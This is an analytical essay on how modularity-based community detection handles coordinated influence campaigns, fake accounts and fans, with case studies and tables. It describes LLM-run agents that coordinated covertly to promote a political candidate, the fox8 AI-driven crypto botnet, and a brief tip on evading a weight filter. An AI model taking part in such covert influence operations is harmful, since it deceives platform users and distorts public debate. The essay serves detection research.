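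Merging and splitting can occur in the same graph. Peixoto built a graph with 30 communities, and modularity maximisation found only 18 groups because it merged several pairs. When he added a much larger community to a similar graph, the method merged small communities and split the large one. A stochastic block model recovered the planted communities in both cases.

### The resolution parameter

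The most common remedy multiplies the degree tax by a number γ, the resolution parameter:

$$Q_\gamma=\sum_c\left(\frac{W_c}{m}-\gamma\left(\frac{S_c}{2m}\right)^2\right)$$

Two groups now merge only if $E>\gamma K_1K_2/2m$. Ordinary modularity has γ = 1, and a higher value gives smaller groups. The campaign that sends 500 to its target becomes a separate group once γ exceeds 5.

Raising γ also makes large communities break up sooner. At γ = 5, the random community with 20 links per member splits once it holds about 13% of the graph's links, instead of two thirds. *Limitation of multi-resolution methods in community detection* (Xiang and Hu, 2011) shows that sometimes no value of γ separates the small communities while keeping the large ones whole. Its example is a ring of six large cliques with two six-node cliques between each neighbouring pair. When the large cliques had 16 nodes, modularity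 found all 18 cliques over a range of γ. When they had 48, they broke into single nodes before the small cliques separated. This limitation depends on the difference in size between the communities, not on the size of the graph, so collecting less data would not remove it.

Lancichinetti and Fortunato found the same conflict in more realistic test graphs of 10,000 nodes, with communities of 10 to 1,000 members and few links between them. Modularity misplaced at least about 10% of the nodes at every value of γ. The graphs were not especially hard, since Infomap, which groups nodes by how a random walker moves among them, recovered the communities perfectly. Peixoto also found no value of γ that recovered all the communities in his graph, which had one large group.

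Even when a good value of γ exists, there is no principle for choosing it in advance, as Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues note in *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach*. In practice, people try several values. *Beyond Direct Retweets* used γ = 2 and explored others to see whether the groups were robust and easy to interpret. That is sensible for describing Italian Twitter, but raising γ until a suspicious group appears is another form of data dredging.

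### The constant Potts model

Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, drop the comparison with a random graph. Their constant Potts model charges a group a fixed amount γ for every pair of members, however active they are. Apart from a constant factor, it maximises

$$\sum_c\left(W_c-\frac{\gamma n_c^2}{2}\right)$$

where $n_c$ is the number of accounts in group c. Two groups merge if $E/(n_1n_2)>\gamma$, that is, if the average weight per pair of accounts between them is above γ. The total weight m no longer appears, so activity elsewhere on the platform has no effect.

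Traag and colleagues call a method resolution-limit-free if running it on any subset of the groups it found, cut off from the rest of the graph, gives the same groups again. They prove that the constant Potts model has this property and that modularity lacks it at any value of γ. They also show that few other sensible methods can have it.

The property does not guarantee that one value of γ suits every community. Suppose that the graph with the campaign of 50 also contains a community of a million people with a strength of 20 million. If almost all of each community's activity stays inside it, the averages are:

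| Accounts | Average weight per pair |
|---|---|
| Within the campaign | 1.8 |
| Within the target community of 10,000 | 0.02 |
| Between the campaign and its target | 0.001 |
| Within the community of a million | 0.00002 |

With γ at 0.01, the campaign and its target are separate, but the community of a million breaks into pieces. With γ at 0.00001, that community stays whole, but the campaign merges with its target. People in a community a hundred times as large don't reply to a hundred times as many others, so large communities are nearly always sparse, and no fixed density can suit communities of all sizes.

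Tests support this. The model did very well on Traag and colleagues' test graphs, but their communities had 20 to 100 members, and the researchers calculated γ from the structure they had built in. It failed on Lancichinetti and Fortunato's graphs with communities of 10 to 1,000 members, even at the best value of γ. *Topic Is Not Agenda* (2026), a study of scientific papers linked by citations, tried eight values of γ. The lowest put about a quarter of the papers in one group, while the highest gave groups too small to match any recognisable field. The researchers chose a value in between by inspecting the largest clusters, which would do little to ensure that a group of 50 was correct.

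Another drawback for finding campaigns is that the model ignores how active each account is. A group of very active people can therefore exceed γ just by replying a lot to everyone, including each other, whereas modularity adjusts for their strength.

Other replacement scores also have problems. Chen, Kuzmin and Szymanski (2015), in *Community Detection via Maximization of Modularity and Its Variants*, recommend "modularity density", which accounts for the share of possible links in a group that exist, to avoid both merging and splitting. *Quality, Stability, and Selection* (2026) tested a version of it for overlapping groups and found that it could favour groups that were too small or too large. On 27 of 32 test graphs, that version gave a single group of all the nodes a score at least as high as the score for the communities the researchers had built into the graph.

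### Reweighting the links

Berry and colleagues keep modularity but change the weights, because a lighter connection between groups lowers the resolution limit. Their method works as follows:

1. For each link, add up the weights of all the links that touch either of its two ends.
2. Find the share of this total that lies on a triangle or a loop of four links together with the link in question.
3. Make that share the link's new weight.
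4. Repeat until the weights settle.

Reweighting keeps links within a close group heavy because they lie on many short loops, while a lone bridge between two groups lies on no short loops and loses its weight. On a ring of 1,000 five-node cliques, a standard search found 108 groups before reweighting, 263 after one round, and all 1,000 after five rounds.

Weighting links by the loops they lie on can fail on social media campaigns. If all 50 campaign accounts reply to the same ten fans, two campaign accounts that also interact with each other form a triangle with each fan. The links to the fans then stay heavy, so the method doesn't remove the connection that causes the merger. If "child" accounts reply only to one "mother" account and never to each other, their links lie on no loops and get a weight of zero, so the campaign loses the links that hold it together.

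Finding the loops also takes a lot of computing. Berry and colleagues suggest that graphs as large as the web may require ignoring the links of the best-connected nodes and examining those nodes individually. On a social platform, these nodes would include the politicians and journalists whom campaigns try to reach. *Enhancing community detection using a network weighting strategy* (2013) uses random walks to calculate the weights instead, because searching for longer loops quickly becomes very slow.

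### Searching again inside each group

An analyst can also cut each group out of the graph and maximise modularity within it. In the example, nearly all the strength in the cut-out graph belongs to the target community, so the threshold for merging rises from 100 to almost 5,000. The campaign's links to that community, with a total weight of 500, are no longer enough to merge the two.

But the community will usually break up too. Fortunato and Barthélemy ran the search again inside the groups of five real networks. A yeast gene network went from 9 groups to 57, and a worm's nervous system from 4 to 15. Every subgroup still had more links inside it than chance predicts in the full network. They warn that the procedure is "not safe", partly because it ignores all links between the original groups, but they think it can give useful indications.

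The analyst would now see the campaign as one small group among many, and some of the others might be products of chance. The campaign might also still be merged with another group. If the community consists of 20 circles of equal strength, each has 5% of the strength in the cut-out graph. A campaign that spreads a tenth of its activity evenly over the circles stands apart, but one that directs that tenth at a single circle merges with it. Lancichinetti and Fortunato point out that searching inside groups also cannot repair a community that the first search split, because the pieces are already in different groups.

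Analysts can look for small groups with less computation by using the intermediate stages of Louvain and Leiden. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (2026), a study of matching records that refer to the same entity, explains that two distinct clusters are unlikely to merge while the algorithms are still moving single nodes. An analyst who saves the early partitions may find the campaign in them, but will have far more groups to check.

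Filtering the graph before searching again, as Nizzoli and colleagues did, can remove the links that cause the merger. If the campaign's 500 replies went to 500 different people, deleting every link of weight 1 would cut it off from the community. But the campaign's 1,225 internal pairs have an average weight of only 1.8, so the filter could remove many of its internal links too. An operator could also defeat the filter by replying twice to each of 250 people.

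## Do campaign accounts form dense groups?

Premise A is that campaign accounts direct more weight at each other than chance predicts. A fair test needs campaigns identified without looking for dense groups, because searching for dense groups will find only the campaigns that form them. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) illustrates what such a search can miss. It linked accounts that amplified, wrote or shared similar things, and many of the resulting groups had only two or three members. The researchers set aside every group of fewer than six because they thought larger groups were more likely to be campaigns. This saved effort, but it would also have excluded any campaign that worked in pairs.

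### Fake trends in Turkey

Around Turkey's 2023 elections, operators pushed topics onto Twitter's list of trends by having bots post large numbers of tweets and delete them soon afterwards, a tactic called ephemeral astroturfing. Researchers can detect this tactic, and so identify a fake trend, without knowing who interacted with whom. In *Large Engagement Networks for Classifying Coordinated Campaigns and Organic Twitter Trends*, Gopalakrishnan, Hossain and colleagues (2025) used this detection method to label 179 trends as fake and collected 135 authentic ones for comparison. For each trend, they built a graph that links two accounts if one retweeted, replied to or quoted the other.

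*Density-aware Walks for Coordinated Campaign Detection*, by the same researchers, reports that the graphs of fake trends are denser. The averages support this, but the individual types mostly don't:

| Type of trend | Graphs | Mean links per account |
|---|---|---|
| **All fake trends** | 179 | 3.9 |
| Reform (organised movements for political change) | 58 | 16.3 |
| Entertainment | 3 | 11.5 |
| Politics | 62 | 3.1 |
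| News | 24 | 3.0 |
| Cult | 6 | 3.0 |
| Finance | 14 | 2.6 |
| Common phrases | 3 | 2.4 |
| Noise | 9 | 2.1 |
| **All authentic trends** | 135 | 3.2 |
| Officially announced political campaigns | 4 | 3.7 |
| News | 52 | 3.4 |

Six of the eight fake types have fewer links per account than the average authentic trend. The overall average for fake trends seems to count every account equally, and without the reform graphs it would be about 3.0, slightly below the authentic 3.2. The density therefore comes mainly from organised movements, whose members may well have known and reposted each other before any bots were involved. The four official political campaigns, which the researchers count as authentic, are also denser than most of the fake trends.

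The graphs also leave out the accounts that matter most for premise A, because the bots had deleted their tweets before the researchers collected the data. The links mostly join people who took up the topic afterwards. The dataset also counts repeated interactions between two accounts only once, so the links have no weights.

The researchers used density to build a classifier called DECODE. From each account, it takes walks of 100 steps along the links, and each step tends to lead to an account about as well connected as the current one. An algorithm designed to learn the meanings of words from their neighbours in sentences turns the walks into 128 numbers for each account. A neural network learns from these numbers to predict whether a whole graph belongs to a fake trend.

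The best version classified 85.2% of the graphs correctly, compared with 73.5% for the best earlier model, which used profile details such as follower counts instead of the walks. Always answering "fake" would be right for 57% of the graphs, and flagging only the reform graphs would be right for 61%, so the walks must capture more than the high density of the reform graphs. This is good evidence that the discussion around a fake trend has a recognisable structure, but weak evidence that the campaign's own accounts link to each other.

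Modularity would not help much with these graphs. Most of them have about three links per account, and a random graph that sparse has a modularity of about 0.56. A search would probably return clear communities in both fake and authentic trends.

### The fox8 botnet

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found one of the first known AI-driven networks by searching Twitter for "as an AI language model", a phrase ChatGPT often uses to begin a refusal. Some operators had posted its answers without reading them. The search found 9,112 accounts that had used the phrase between October 2022 and April 2023. The researchers checked 100 by hand, and 76 were probably people quoting ChatGPT. Several of the others kept linking to the same three websites, one of them called fox8.news. The researchers then collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of the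 three and named the network fox8, which mainly promoted cryptocurrency.

They mapped three kinds of links within the network:

- **Follows.** The average account followed 13.4 others in the network, and 13.7 others followed it. The numbers varied little from account to account, unlike on Twitter generally, where a few accounts have most of the followers. The researchers concluded that somebody had engineered the pattern.
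- **Replies.** The average account had replied to about three others. The chance that one account had replied to another was 0.2%, compared with 0.016% in a comparison group of 7,972 other accounts that had posted the phrase.
- **Retweets.** These formed a network much like the replies.

The chance of a reply link between two accounts was more than twelve times higher among the bots than in the comparison group, but this partly reflects the sizes of the groups. A 0.2% chance among 1,140 bots gives each about 2.3 reply partners in its own group, while a 0.016% chance among 7,972 comparison accounts gives each about 1.3, so the bots had less than twice as many. The test was still demanding because the comparison group consisted of people with a common interest in AI. A random sample of users would probably have had no links at all.

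Most of the network's activity was directed at accounts outside it. The average account followed about 140 others, so only about a tenth of its follows were inside the network. About 54 of its roughly 150 tweets (36%) were replies, and most of those also went to outsiders unless it wrote to its three partners inside the network many times each.

The fox8 accounts therefore satisfy premise A easily, since 1,140 random Twitter users would hardly ever follow each other. But premise A is not enough for modularity to find them. By the merging condition in the previous section, modularity merges the network into the cryptocurrency community if that community's share of the bots' follows exceeds its share of all follows on Twitter. This is likely, because the accounts outside the network that the bots retweeted and answered most were mostly about cryptocurrency. In a small graph of only the bots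 and the comparison group, modularity would probably separate the two easily, because there were hardly any links between them.

Fox8 may be easier to detect than networks that posted no refusals, because an operator who leaves refusals in the feed may also be careless about links. The researchers also could not confirm from the text alone that a language model had written the posts, since the detectors they tried could not reliably tell the bots from people.

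### Agents with a shared goal

In a simulation, researchers know exactly which accounts belong to the campaign. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network of 50 agents, each run by a language model. Ten had instructions to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 represented ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of the ordinary users shared the campaign's political views and half opposed them. In each of 50 rounds, a recommendation system showed the agents posts, and they chose whether to post, comment, re-share or follow.

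No human told the agents how to coordinate. The researchers varied only what the ten campaign agents knew, and ran each condition three times:

- **Common goal.** The agents knew the goal but not who their teammates were.
- **Teammate awareness.** They also knew which accounts were on their side.
- **Collective decisions.** Every five rounds, they also reviewed their results and proposed strategies in a private channel. A separate agent combined the proposals into a plan.

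| Measure, for the campaign agents | Common goal | Teammate awareness | Collective decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of re-shares that went to teammates | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Share of comments that went to teammates | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Density (share of possible links that existed) | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Clustering (how often an agent's contacts were also linked to each other) | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
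| Reciprocity (share of links that ran both ways) | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Similarity of the posts they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

A campaign agent picking accounts at random would have picked teammates 18% of the time (9 out of 49). The agents picked teammates more often than this in every condition, by a wide margin for re-shares and a smaller one for follows, where the share rose from 27% to 35%. Ordinary agents had a similarity of only 0.11 in the posts they re-shared. Knowing the teammates' names had almost as much effect as planning together. One agent explained a re-share by saying the post "strongly supports my teammate's message".

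This is the clearest evidence for premise A, but the experiment's design favours that result. Only campaign agents had the hashtag at first, so an agent told to spread it would naturally re-share its teammates' posts even without knowing who they were. The campaign also made up a fifth of the network, and its members had 50 rounds to find each other. Ten accounts on a platform of millions might never see each other's posts unless somebody told them where to look.

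The researchers report the density of the campaign group but not that of the 20 ordinary agents who shared its politics. That comparison would have shown whether the density came from the campaign or from agreement. In the first condition, agents who had a common goal but did not know their teammates formed about 67 of the 90 possible links, which suggests that agreement can produce many links.

### Fake identities as a dense region

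Security researchers had relied on a version of premise A long before language models. They call the many fake identities that one person creates to gain influence "Sybils". Around 2006 to 2010, several teams proposed ways to find them from friendship links alone. These defences made two assumptions:

1. An attacker can create as many fake accounts, and as many links between them, as he likes.
2. He can get only a limited number of links to real users, because most people refuse friend requests from strangers.

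If both are true, the fakes form a region with many links inside and few leading out. A defence starts from an account known to be real and takes short random walks along the links. These walks rarely cross into the fake region, so accounts they seldom reach are suspicious.

Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, showed that four such methods, which look very different, all essentially rank accounts by how well they connect to the trusted account, then cut off the ranking at some point. On an artificial network with two communities of 256 accounts each, the rankings agreed strongly only when the cutoff came after exactly 256 accounts, which was the trusted account's own community. Within that community and beyond it, the methods ordered accounts quite differently.

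The researchers then replaced these defences with an ordinary community detection algorithm. It starts from the trusted account and keeps adding the neighbour that gives the group the lowest conductance, a score that is low when few of a group's links lead outside it. It found fakes about as well as the specialised methods.

A defence that amounts to community detection can mistake real users for fakes, because real users form communities too. The researchers took eight real networks whose modularity ranged from 0.28 to 0.79 and attached an artificial region of fakes to each. They measured how often a method ranked a random fake below a random real user, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The more clearly the real users divided into communities, the worse the methods did (a correlation of −0.81), and on the most divided networks they came close to guessing. A real user in a distant community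 has few links to the trusted account, just as a fake does.

In these experiments, the researchers built the fake region themselves, with dense links inside it. They did not test whether real attackers build such regions.

### Fake accounts on Renren and Tuenti

Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011), in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, checked this on Renren, then the largest social network in China, with 120 million users. The company gave them data on about 660,000 fake accounts it had banned. Most had no friendship link to any other fake account, though the paper gives the share as over 70% in one place and 80% in another.

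The fakes that did have links to other fakes formed 7,094 separate groups, nearly all with fewer than ten members. The largest had 63,541 accounts, with 134,941 links inside the group and 9,848,881 to real users, or about 73 for every internal link. Every group had more links to real users than among its own members, so none met the defences' assumptions.

The fakes also seem to have linked to each other by accident. The researchers took 1,000 accounts from the largest group and ordered each one's friendships by when they formed. Links to other fakes fell at almost random points in the sequence, whereas an attacker who wanted the fakes to look popular would have linked them to each other before approaching real people. The software that ran the fake accounts probably sent requests to popular users, some of whom were other fakes, which accept nearly every request.

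The large group still satisfies premise A as worded. If Renren's users had 50 friends on average, the network's total strength would be 6 billion. The group's accounts have a strength of about 10.1 million, and about 0.17% of that would fall inside the group by chance. The actual share is 2.7%, about 16 times as much. The remaining 97.3% goes to real users, who have 99.8% of the total strength, so real communities receive, on average, about 97.5% of what chance predicts. Any community that the fakes befriended just 3% more often than average would therefore receive more than its chance share, and merging the group into it would raise modularity, even though the group's internal share is 16 times what chance predicts.

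The fakes' friends were much less likely to be friends with each other than real users' friends were. In a hand-checked sample of 1,000 fakes and 1,000 real users, the researchers calculated how often an account's first 50 friends were friends with each other. The average was 0.0386 for real users and 0.0006 for fakes. Real people befriend classmates and colleagues who know one another, whereas the fakes had befriended strangers from all over the network.

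This evidence has its own selection problem. The researchers' detector had found about 100,000 of the accounts partly because their friends did not know each other, so finding few dense groups among them is partly circular. Renren had caught the other 560,000 mainly through spam thresholds, checks for suspicious words and links, and user complaints. These methods would tend to miss fake accounts that interacted only with each other. Most of the accounts were also spammers, and accounts in a political campaign may behave differently.

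*Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, by Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, found more links among fake accounts on Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users. The study ranked all users by how likely short random walks from accounts that staff had checked were to reach them, adjusted for their number of friends. Almost all of the 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. Only about 5% of the accounts that staff inspected after user complaints were fake.

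The researchers found dense connections among Tuenti's fakes, and the 50,000 lowest-ranked fakes were rarely isolated from one another. This differs from Renren partly because Tuenti was invitation-only, so every new account began with a link to its inviter, and partly because the method picks out accounts with few links to real users, whose remaining links tend to be to other fakes. Above the lowest 200,000 accounts, the share of fakes fell to about 50% and then to about 10%, because fakes that had befriended many real users ranked higher.

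Even the fakes at Tuenti did not all form clusters. Three of their largest groups were shaped like trees, which have just enough links to hold their members together. When the researchers ran Louvain on the whole network, each of the ten largest communities contained hundreds of the 50,000 lowest-ranked fakes, mixed in with real people.

Later work moved away from the assumption that fake accounts form a tight group. Alvisi and colleagues, who proposed a defence with proven guarantees, acknowledged in *Communities, Random Walks, and Social Sybil Defense* that there was a gap between such theory and real attacks, citing Renren as an example. Boshmaf (2016) describes Íntegro, a system that first predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes. In a trial at Tuenti, its precision was up to ten times that of the random-walk ranking. *Friend or Faux* (2020) presents a Facebook system that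 judges new accounts by whom they try to befriend and how those people respond. With only a few friend requests per account, it ranked a random fake as more suspicious than a random real user over 90% of the time. Both systems look for evidence in the links between fakes and real users, which were nearly all the links that Renren's fakes had.

### Campaigns that reply to strangers

Influence campaigns may have even less reason than spammers to link their accounts. Their operators want to reach people outside the campaign, and one way is to reply to widely read posts. In *Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations*, Pote, Elmas and colleagues studied Twitter campaigns in which many accounts replied to the same person, to support or harass that person or to influence their followers. The main targets were influential people. No earlier study had analysed the tactic or offered a way to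 detect it, which suggests that research had concentrated on accounts that repost each other or post the same things.

In 2024, researchers at Clemson University described 686 accounts on X that posted AI-written replies. The accounts replied to outsiders and not to each other, so a graph of replies among them would have had no links.

Language models may make this pattern more common. Yang and Menczer point out that older bots mostly carried out simple instructions, such as following accounts or amplifying a message, and could rarely hold a natural conversation. These bots could easily boost each other, but it used to take a person to write a reply that fit what a stranger had said. A model can write such replies in large numbers. The simulated agents, however, boosted each other heavily as soon as they shared a goal. It is unclear which tendency dominates on real platforms, and the nine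 networks in Meta's August 2026 report are too few to settle the question.

### Four shapes and what modularity does with them

The cases so far differ mainly in where the campaign's replies go. Take a graph with a total weight of 50 million, as in the previous section, and a campaign of 50 accounts that write 5,000 replies in a month. The replies could form any of four shapes:

- **Clique.** The 50 accounts reply only to each other.
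- **Star.** Forty-nine accounts reply to the fiftieth, a "mother" account. It also receives 10,000 replies from 2,000 real fans, who reply to nobody else.
- **Two-sided.** All 50 reply to the same 20 journalists and never to each other.
- **Scattered.** Each account replies to different strangers all over the platform.

The edge weight expected inside the campaign by chance is $S^2/4m$, where S is the total strength of its accounts and m is the total edge weight of the graph.

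| Shape | Weight inside the campaign | Expected by chance | Where the best partition puts the accounts | Closest real or simulated case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clique | 5,000 | 0.5 | In a group of their own | Simulated agents |
| Star | 5,000 | 2 | In a group with the 2,000 fans | "Mother-Child" network |
| Two-sided | 0 | 0.125 | With the journalists' communities | Coordinated reply attacks |
| Scattered | 0 | 0.125 | Spread over many communities | Most fakes on Renren |

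Modularity puts the campaign's accounts in a group of their own only for the clique. Even then, it can merge them with a community if they also reply to outsiders.

The star easily satisfies premise A, with 5,000 replies where 2 would be expected by chance. But the fans join the group too, as the politician's real supporters did in the earlier example. The group has 2,050 members, so flagging all of them would give a precision of 2.4%. The star also isn't dense in the usual sense, because only 49 of the 1,225 possible pairs among the 50 accounts are linked. Modularity compares weights with those expected by chance and doesn't require every pair of members to be linked, so it treats the star and the clique much alike.

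Modularity can't return a campaign with a two-sided or scattered shape as a group. Splitting up accounts that have no links to each other always raises the score, so the partition with the highest modularity never contains a group whose members don't interact. Unlike the merging of small groups, this doesn't depend on the size of the graph, and raising the resolution parameter γ doesn't change it.

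Keeping the direction of replies doesn't solve the problem either. If the 50 accounts receive no replies, the expected and actual weights between them are both 0 in the directed formula, so grouping them together neither raises nor lowers the score.

The algorithm then places each account in the community that best fits its links. If the 20 journalists belong to one community, all 50 accounts are placed in it, along with what may be thousands of innocent readers. If the journalists belong to several communities, an account that replied mostly to sports writers may be placed among football fans and another in a political community. A similarity graph can regroup the accounts in a two-sided campaign because they share the same targets, but it also links them to the journalists' regular commenters. In a scattered campaign, the accounts share no targets, so any link between them must come from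 other behaviour, such as wording or timing.

The number of links inside a two-sided or scattered campaign is not a warning sign. Fifty ordinary users who wrote the same number of replies would have an expected total weight of 0.125 between them, so they would usually have no links either.

Real campaigns can combine these shapes. The fox8 accounts followed each other in a regular pattern but also followed and replied to many outsiders. *Israel-Hamas War on X* found subnetworks with different strategies, which fits earlier research in which campaigns often ran several subnetworks that barely overlapped. The same accounts might look like a clique when analyzed by one kind of link and like unrelated individuals when analyzed by another.

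Ordinary users form similar groups. *Followback Clusters, Satellite Audiences, and Bridge Nodes* (Beers, Schafer et al., 2023) maps Twitter discussion of the 2020 US election and describes, among other structures, communities of people who follow back those who follow them. In a graph of follows, such a community could look much like fox8.

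## Ordinary communities that look coordinated

Premise D, that no innocent group produces the same pattern as a campaign, can fail. For example, 40 fans of a singer could switch on notifications for her account and repost all 30 of her posts in a month, each within a minute, without ever having spoken to one another. An operator could also use a program to make 40 accounts repost 30 of a politician's posts, each within a minute. If an analyst linked accounts by the number of posts they both reposted, each group would have 780 pairs of accounts, each with a weight of 30.

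Modularity depends only on that table of weights, because the strengths and the total weight are sums of its entries. If two graphs differ only in that one contains the fans and the other the program's accounts, every partition has the same score in both, and Leiden makes the same moves if it uses the same random numbers. Switching to the constant Potts model or a stochastic block model doesn't help, because those methods start from the same table. Comparing the graph with randomised copies doesn't help either, because neither group's links arose by chance. The analyst discarded the information that separates the groups, such as the laptop's internet address, when turning posts into weights.

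Real groups are less tidy than this, because fans sleep and miss posts, and a careful operator adds random delays. It therefore takes evidence to tell whether ordinary people produce a table close enough to a campaign's to mislead an analyst.

The analyst's exact claim also matters. Fans who agree in a group chat to push a hashtag at eight o'clock are acting on a shared plan, so by the earlier definition they are running a legitimate coordinated campaign, as the residents' association did with its bus route. An analyst who calls them coordinated is right, but would be wrong to add that their accounts are fake or that a hidden operator directs them. The fans with notifications have no plan, so even calling them coordinated is a mistake.

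### Fans and protesters

K-pop (Korean pop music) fans posted over 6 billion tweets in 2019, according to Graphika's *(Don't) Blame it on the Bots* (2025). Real people wrote these posts, though such volumes can look automated, and some of the fans were well organised. They mobilised to reverse Twitter's removal of the singer Kim Jong-hyun's account and coordinated during the Black Lives Matter protests. Graphika sells analysis of online communities, so it has a commercial reason to argue that counting bots is not enough.

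The same article cites other researchers' findings that Botometer, a once widely used tool for estimating whether a Twitter account was a bot, classified roughly half of the members of the US Congress and 18% of Reuters journalists as bots. Analysts often check a suspicious cluster with a bot detector, so these errors on single accounts matter for clusters too. If heavy, regular posting raises both the weights between accounts and their bot scores, the detector adds less independent evidence of coordination than it seems to.

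Modularity-based clustering can pick out protest movements. *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (Hristakieva, Cresci and colleagues, 2022) re-examines the tweets about the 2019 UK election in which Nizzoli and colleagues had found seven communities using Louvain. Two of the seven were grassroots campaigns that used the election to draw attention to other causes. One, with 296 accounts, opposed a change in the state pension age that affected women born in the 1950s. The other was the tightly coordinated group of 101 accounts opposed to the loan charge.

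The pension campaigners' activity resembles that of a bot network. Their 296 accounts sent about 140,000 tweets in a month, or around 15 a day each, and fewer than 10,000 were distinct. Much of the resemblance arises because the data covered only the heaviest retweeters, and even the Labour supporters averaged about 13 tweets a day.

Hristakieva and colleagues tried to separate harmful groups from harmless ones by adding information that the graph lacked. They used a classifier trained to recognise propaganda on 51,000 news articles from 94 outlets rated as propagandistic and 10 others. They joined each user's own tweets into article-length pieces, scored the pieces, and averaged the scores within each community. Then they repeated the average for only the more coordinated members, raising the coordination threshold step by step. The pension group's score fell by 37% as the threshold rose,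 and the loan-charge group had the lowest scores of all. The researchers judged both groups harmless, which is consistent with the groups' tweets.

The method's results for other communities are less reassuring. As coordination increased, propaganda scores rose by 26% in a community of 2,258 accounts that promoted tactical voting against the Conservatives, and by 10% in a small group that attacked Labour over antisemitism. Hristakieva and colleagues concluded that both showed features of harmful behaviour. But the tactical voters' tweets included ordinary electioneering, such as appeals to register to vote and links to an article by a lifelong Conservative who could not support Boris Johnson. The loan-charge group's score also rose with coordination, by 21%, and the group was classed as harmless only because its score started low. The researchers acknowledge that they had no confirmed labels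 to check their results against. Their classifier may have cleared two innocent communities while wrongly flagging a third.

### Politicians reacting to the news

Before language models became common, Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) tested premise D in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, which examines whether graphs of coordinated behaviour can distinguish campaigns from legitimate communities. Earlier studies had usually compared campaigns with random users, who have little reason to act alike. Vargas and colleagues compared ten state-backed campaigns from Twitter's public archives with 527 accounts from the US Congress, 568 from the UK Parliament, 818 belonging to security researchers and 543 random accounts.

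The method had three steps:

1. For each community, build six graphs per day. In one, a link means that an account retweeted another member of the community. In the other five, it means that two accounts did the same thing within a minute of each other: posted the same text, retweeted the same account, used the same hashtag, mentioned the same user or shared the same web address.
2. Measure seven properties of each graph, such as the number of links and the size of the largest connected component. This gives 42 numbers per community per day. A weekly version combines the graphs of seven days.
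3. Train a random forest, a set of 100 decision trees that vote, on the previous 60 days, and have it label new activity as campaign or legitimate.

In the easier test, the new activity came from communities the classifier had already seen. In the harder one, it came from a campaign and a legitimate community that were both absent from the training data, which is the situation an analyst faces when looking for an unknown campaign. The researchers also varied the number of legitimate communities per campaign.

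| Weekly graphs | Campaigns to legitimate communities | Precision | Share of campaign activity found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities already seen | 5 to 15 | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| New communities | 5 to 15 | 60.2% | 87.7% |
| Communities already seen | 2 to 18 | 98.0% | 97.1% |
| New communities | 2 to 18 | 28.3% | 71.5% |

These figures are for a community's activity as a whole, so a false positive means that the classifier mistook legitimate activity, such as a week of parliamentary debate, for a campaign. A rough calculation suggests that it flagged 20% to 30% of the legitimate activity in the harder tests. Precision was much lower in the last row mainly because there was less campaign activity to find.

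Vargas and colleagues then examined the ten days on which the classifier most often mistook legitimate activity for a campaign. On three of them, many people had an obvious shared reason to use the same hashtag in the same minute. Members of Congress were reacting to the State of the Union address on one day in February 2019 and to the president's declaration of a national emergency on another. On the third day, British MPs were marking Remembrance Sunday.

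The researchers found no event behind the other seven days, which had little coordinated activity but several kinds of it at once. Most errors in any single run also fell outside the days the classifier consistently misjudged. Ignoring activity around major events would therefore remove only a small part of the problem.

The classifier's rules help explain the rest. It relied mostly on retweets and treated large retweet graphs as a sign of a legitimate community, because politicians and academics retweet their colleagues. A legitimate community that acted together in some other way would lack that sign. The campaigns also differed from one another. When the researchers plotted the 42 numbers on a map, each campaign formed its own cluster with little overlap, so learning to recognise some campaigns gave limited help in recognising others.

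The test was still easier for the classifier than a real platform would be. It included no fans or protest movements, and two of its four legitimate communities were made up of politicians' accounts, which staff often post to on a schedule. Vargas and colleagues concluded that the method was not ready for use at scale, and that coordination is a spectrum that includes legitimate communities.

### Do states coordinate with each other?

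A comparison group can also overturn a finding. Wang and colleagues added up the retweets, quotes, replies and mentions between accounts that Twitter had attributed to different states' campaigns, and reported "intentional, strategic interaction amongst thirteen different states". *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the claim with data on 26 campaigns from 16 countries. It compared about 17,000 campaign accounts with about 296,000 controls, ordinary users who had posted on the same topics as each campaign during the same period.

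The added-up figures again suggested partnerships. Accounts run from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates seemed to have a relationship with accounts run from Qatar, and so did Iran's with Cuba's. To see whether such links were unusual, Pantè and colleagues gave each account i a score for its attention to another state c:

$$\text{attention}_i(c)=\frac{R_{ic}}{R_i}\cdot\frac{R_{ic}}{N_c}$$

Here $R_{ic}$ is the number of times i retweeted accounts from state c, $R_i$ is its total number of retweets, and $N_c$ is the number of original posts by state c's accounts. Replies have a separate score. An account that retweeted another state's campaign ten times scores 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 if it made 20 retweets in total and the campaign made 50 original posts. It scores only 0.005 × 0.001 = 0.000005 if it made 2,000 retweets and the campaign made 10,000 original posts.

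The researchers then tested whether campaign accounts tended to score higher than the controls. They also ran this kind of test on five measures of similarity, including shared hashtags, shared links and similar wording. None of the 197 tests gave a significant result. For Egypt and the UAE with Qatar, the p-values were 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies, so the campaign accounts scored about as high as ordinary people discussing the same subjects. A shared topic is enough to explain the links. Egypt and the UAE had also cut diplomatic ties with Qatar in 2017, so accounts on the two sides could have had much to discuss without collaborating.

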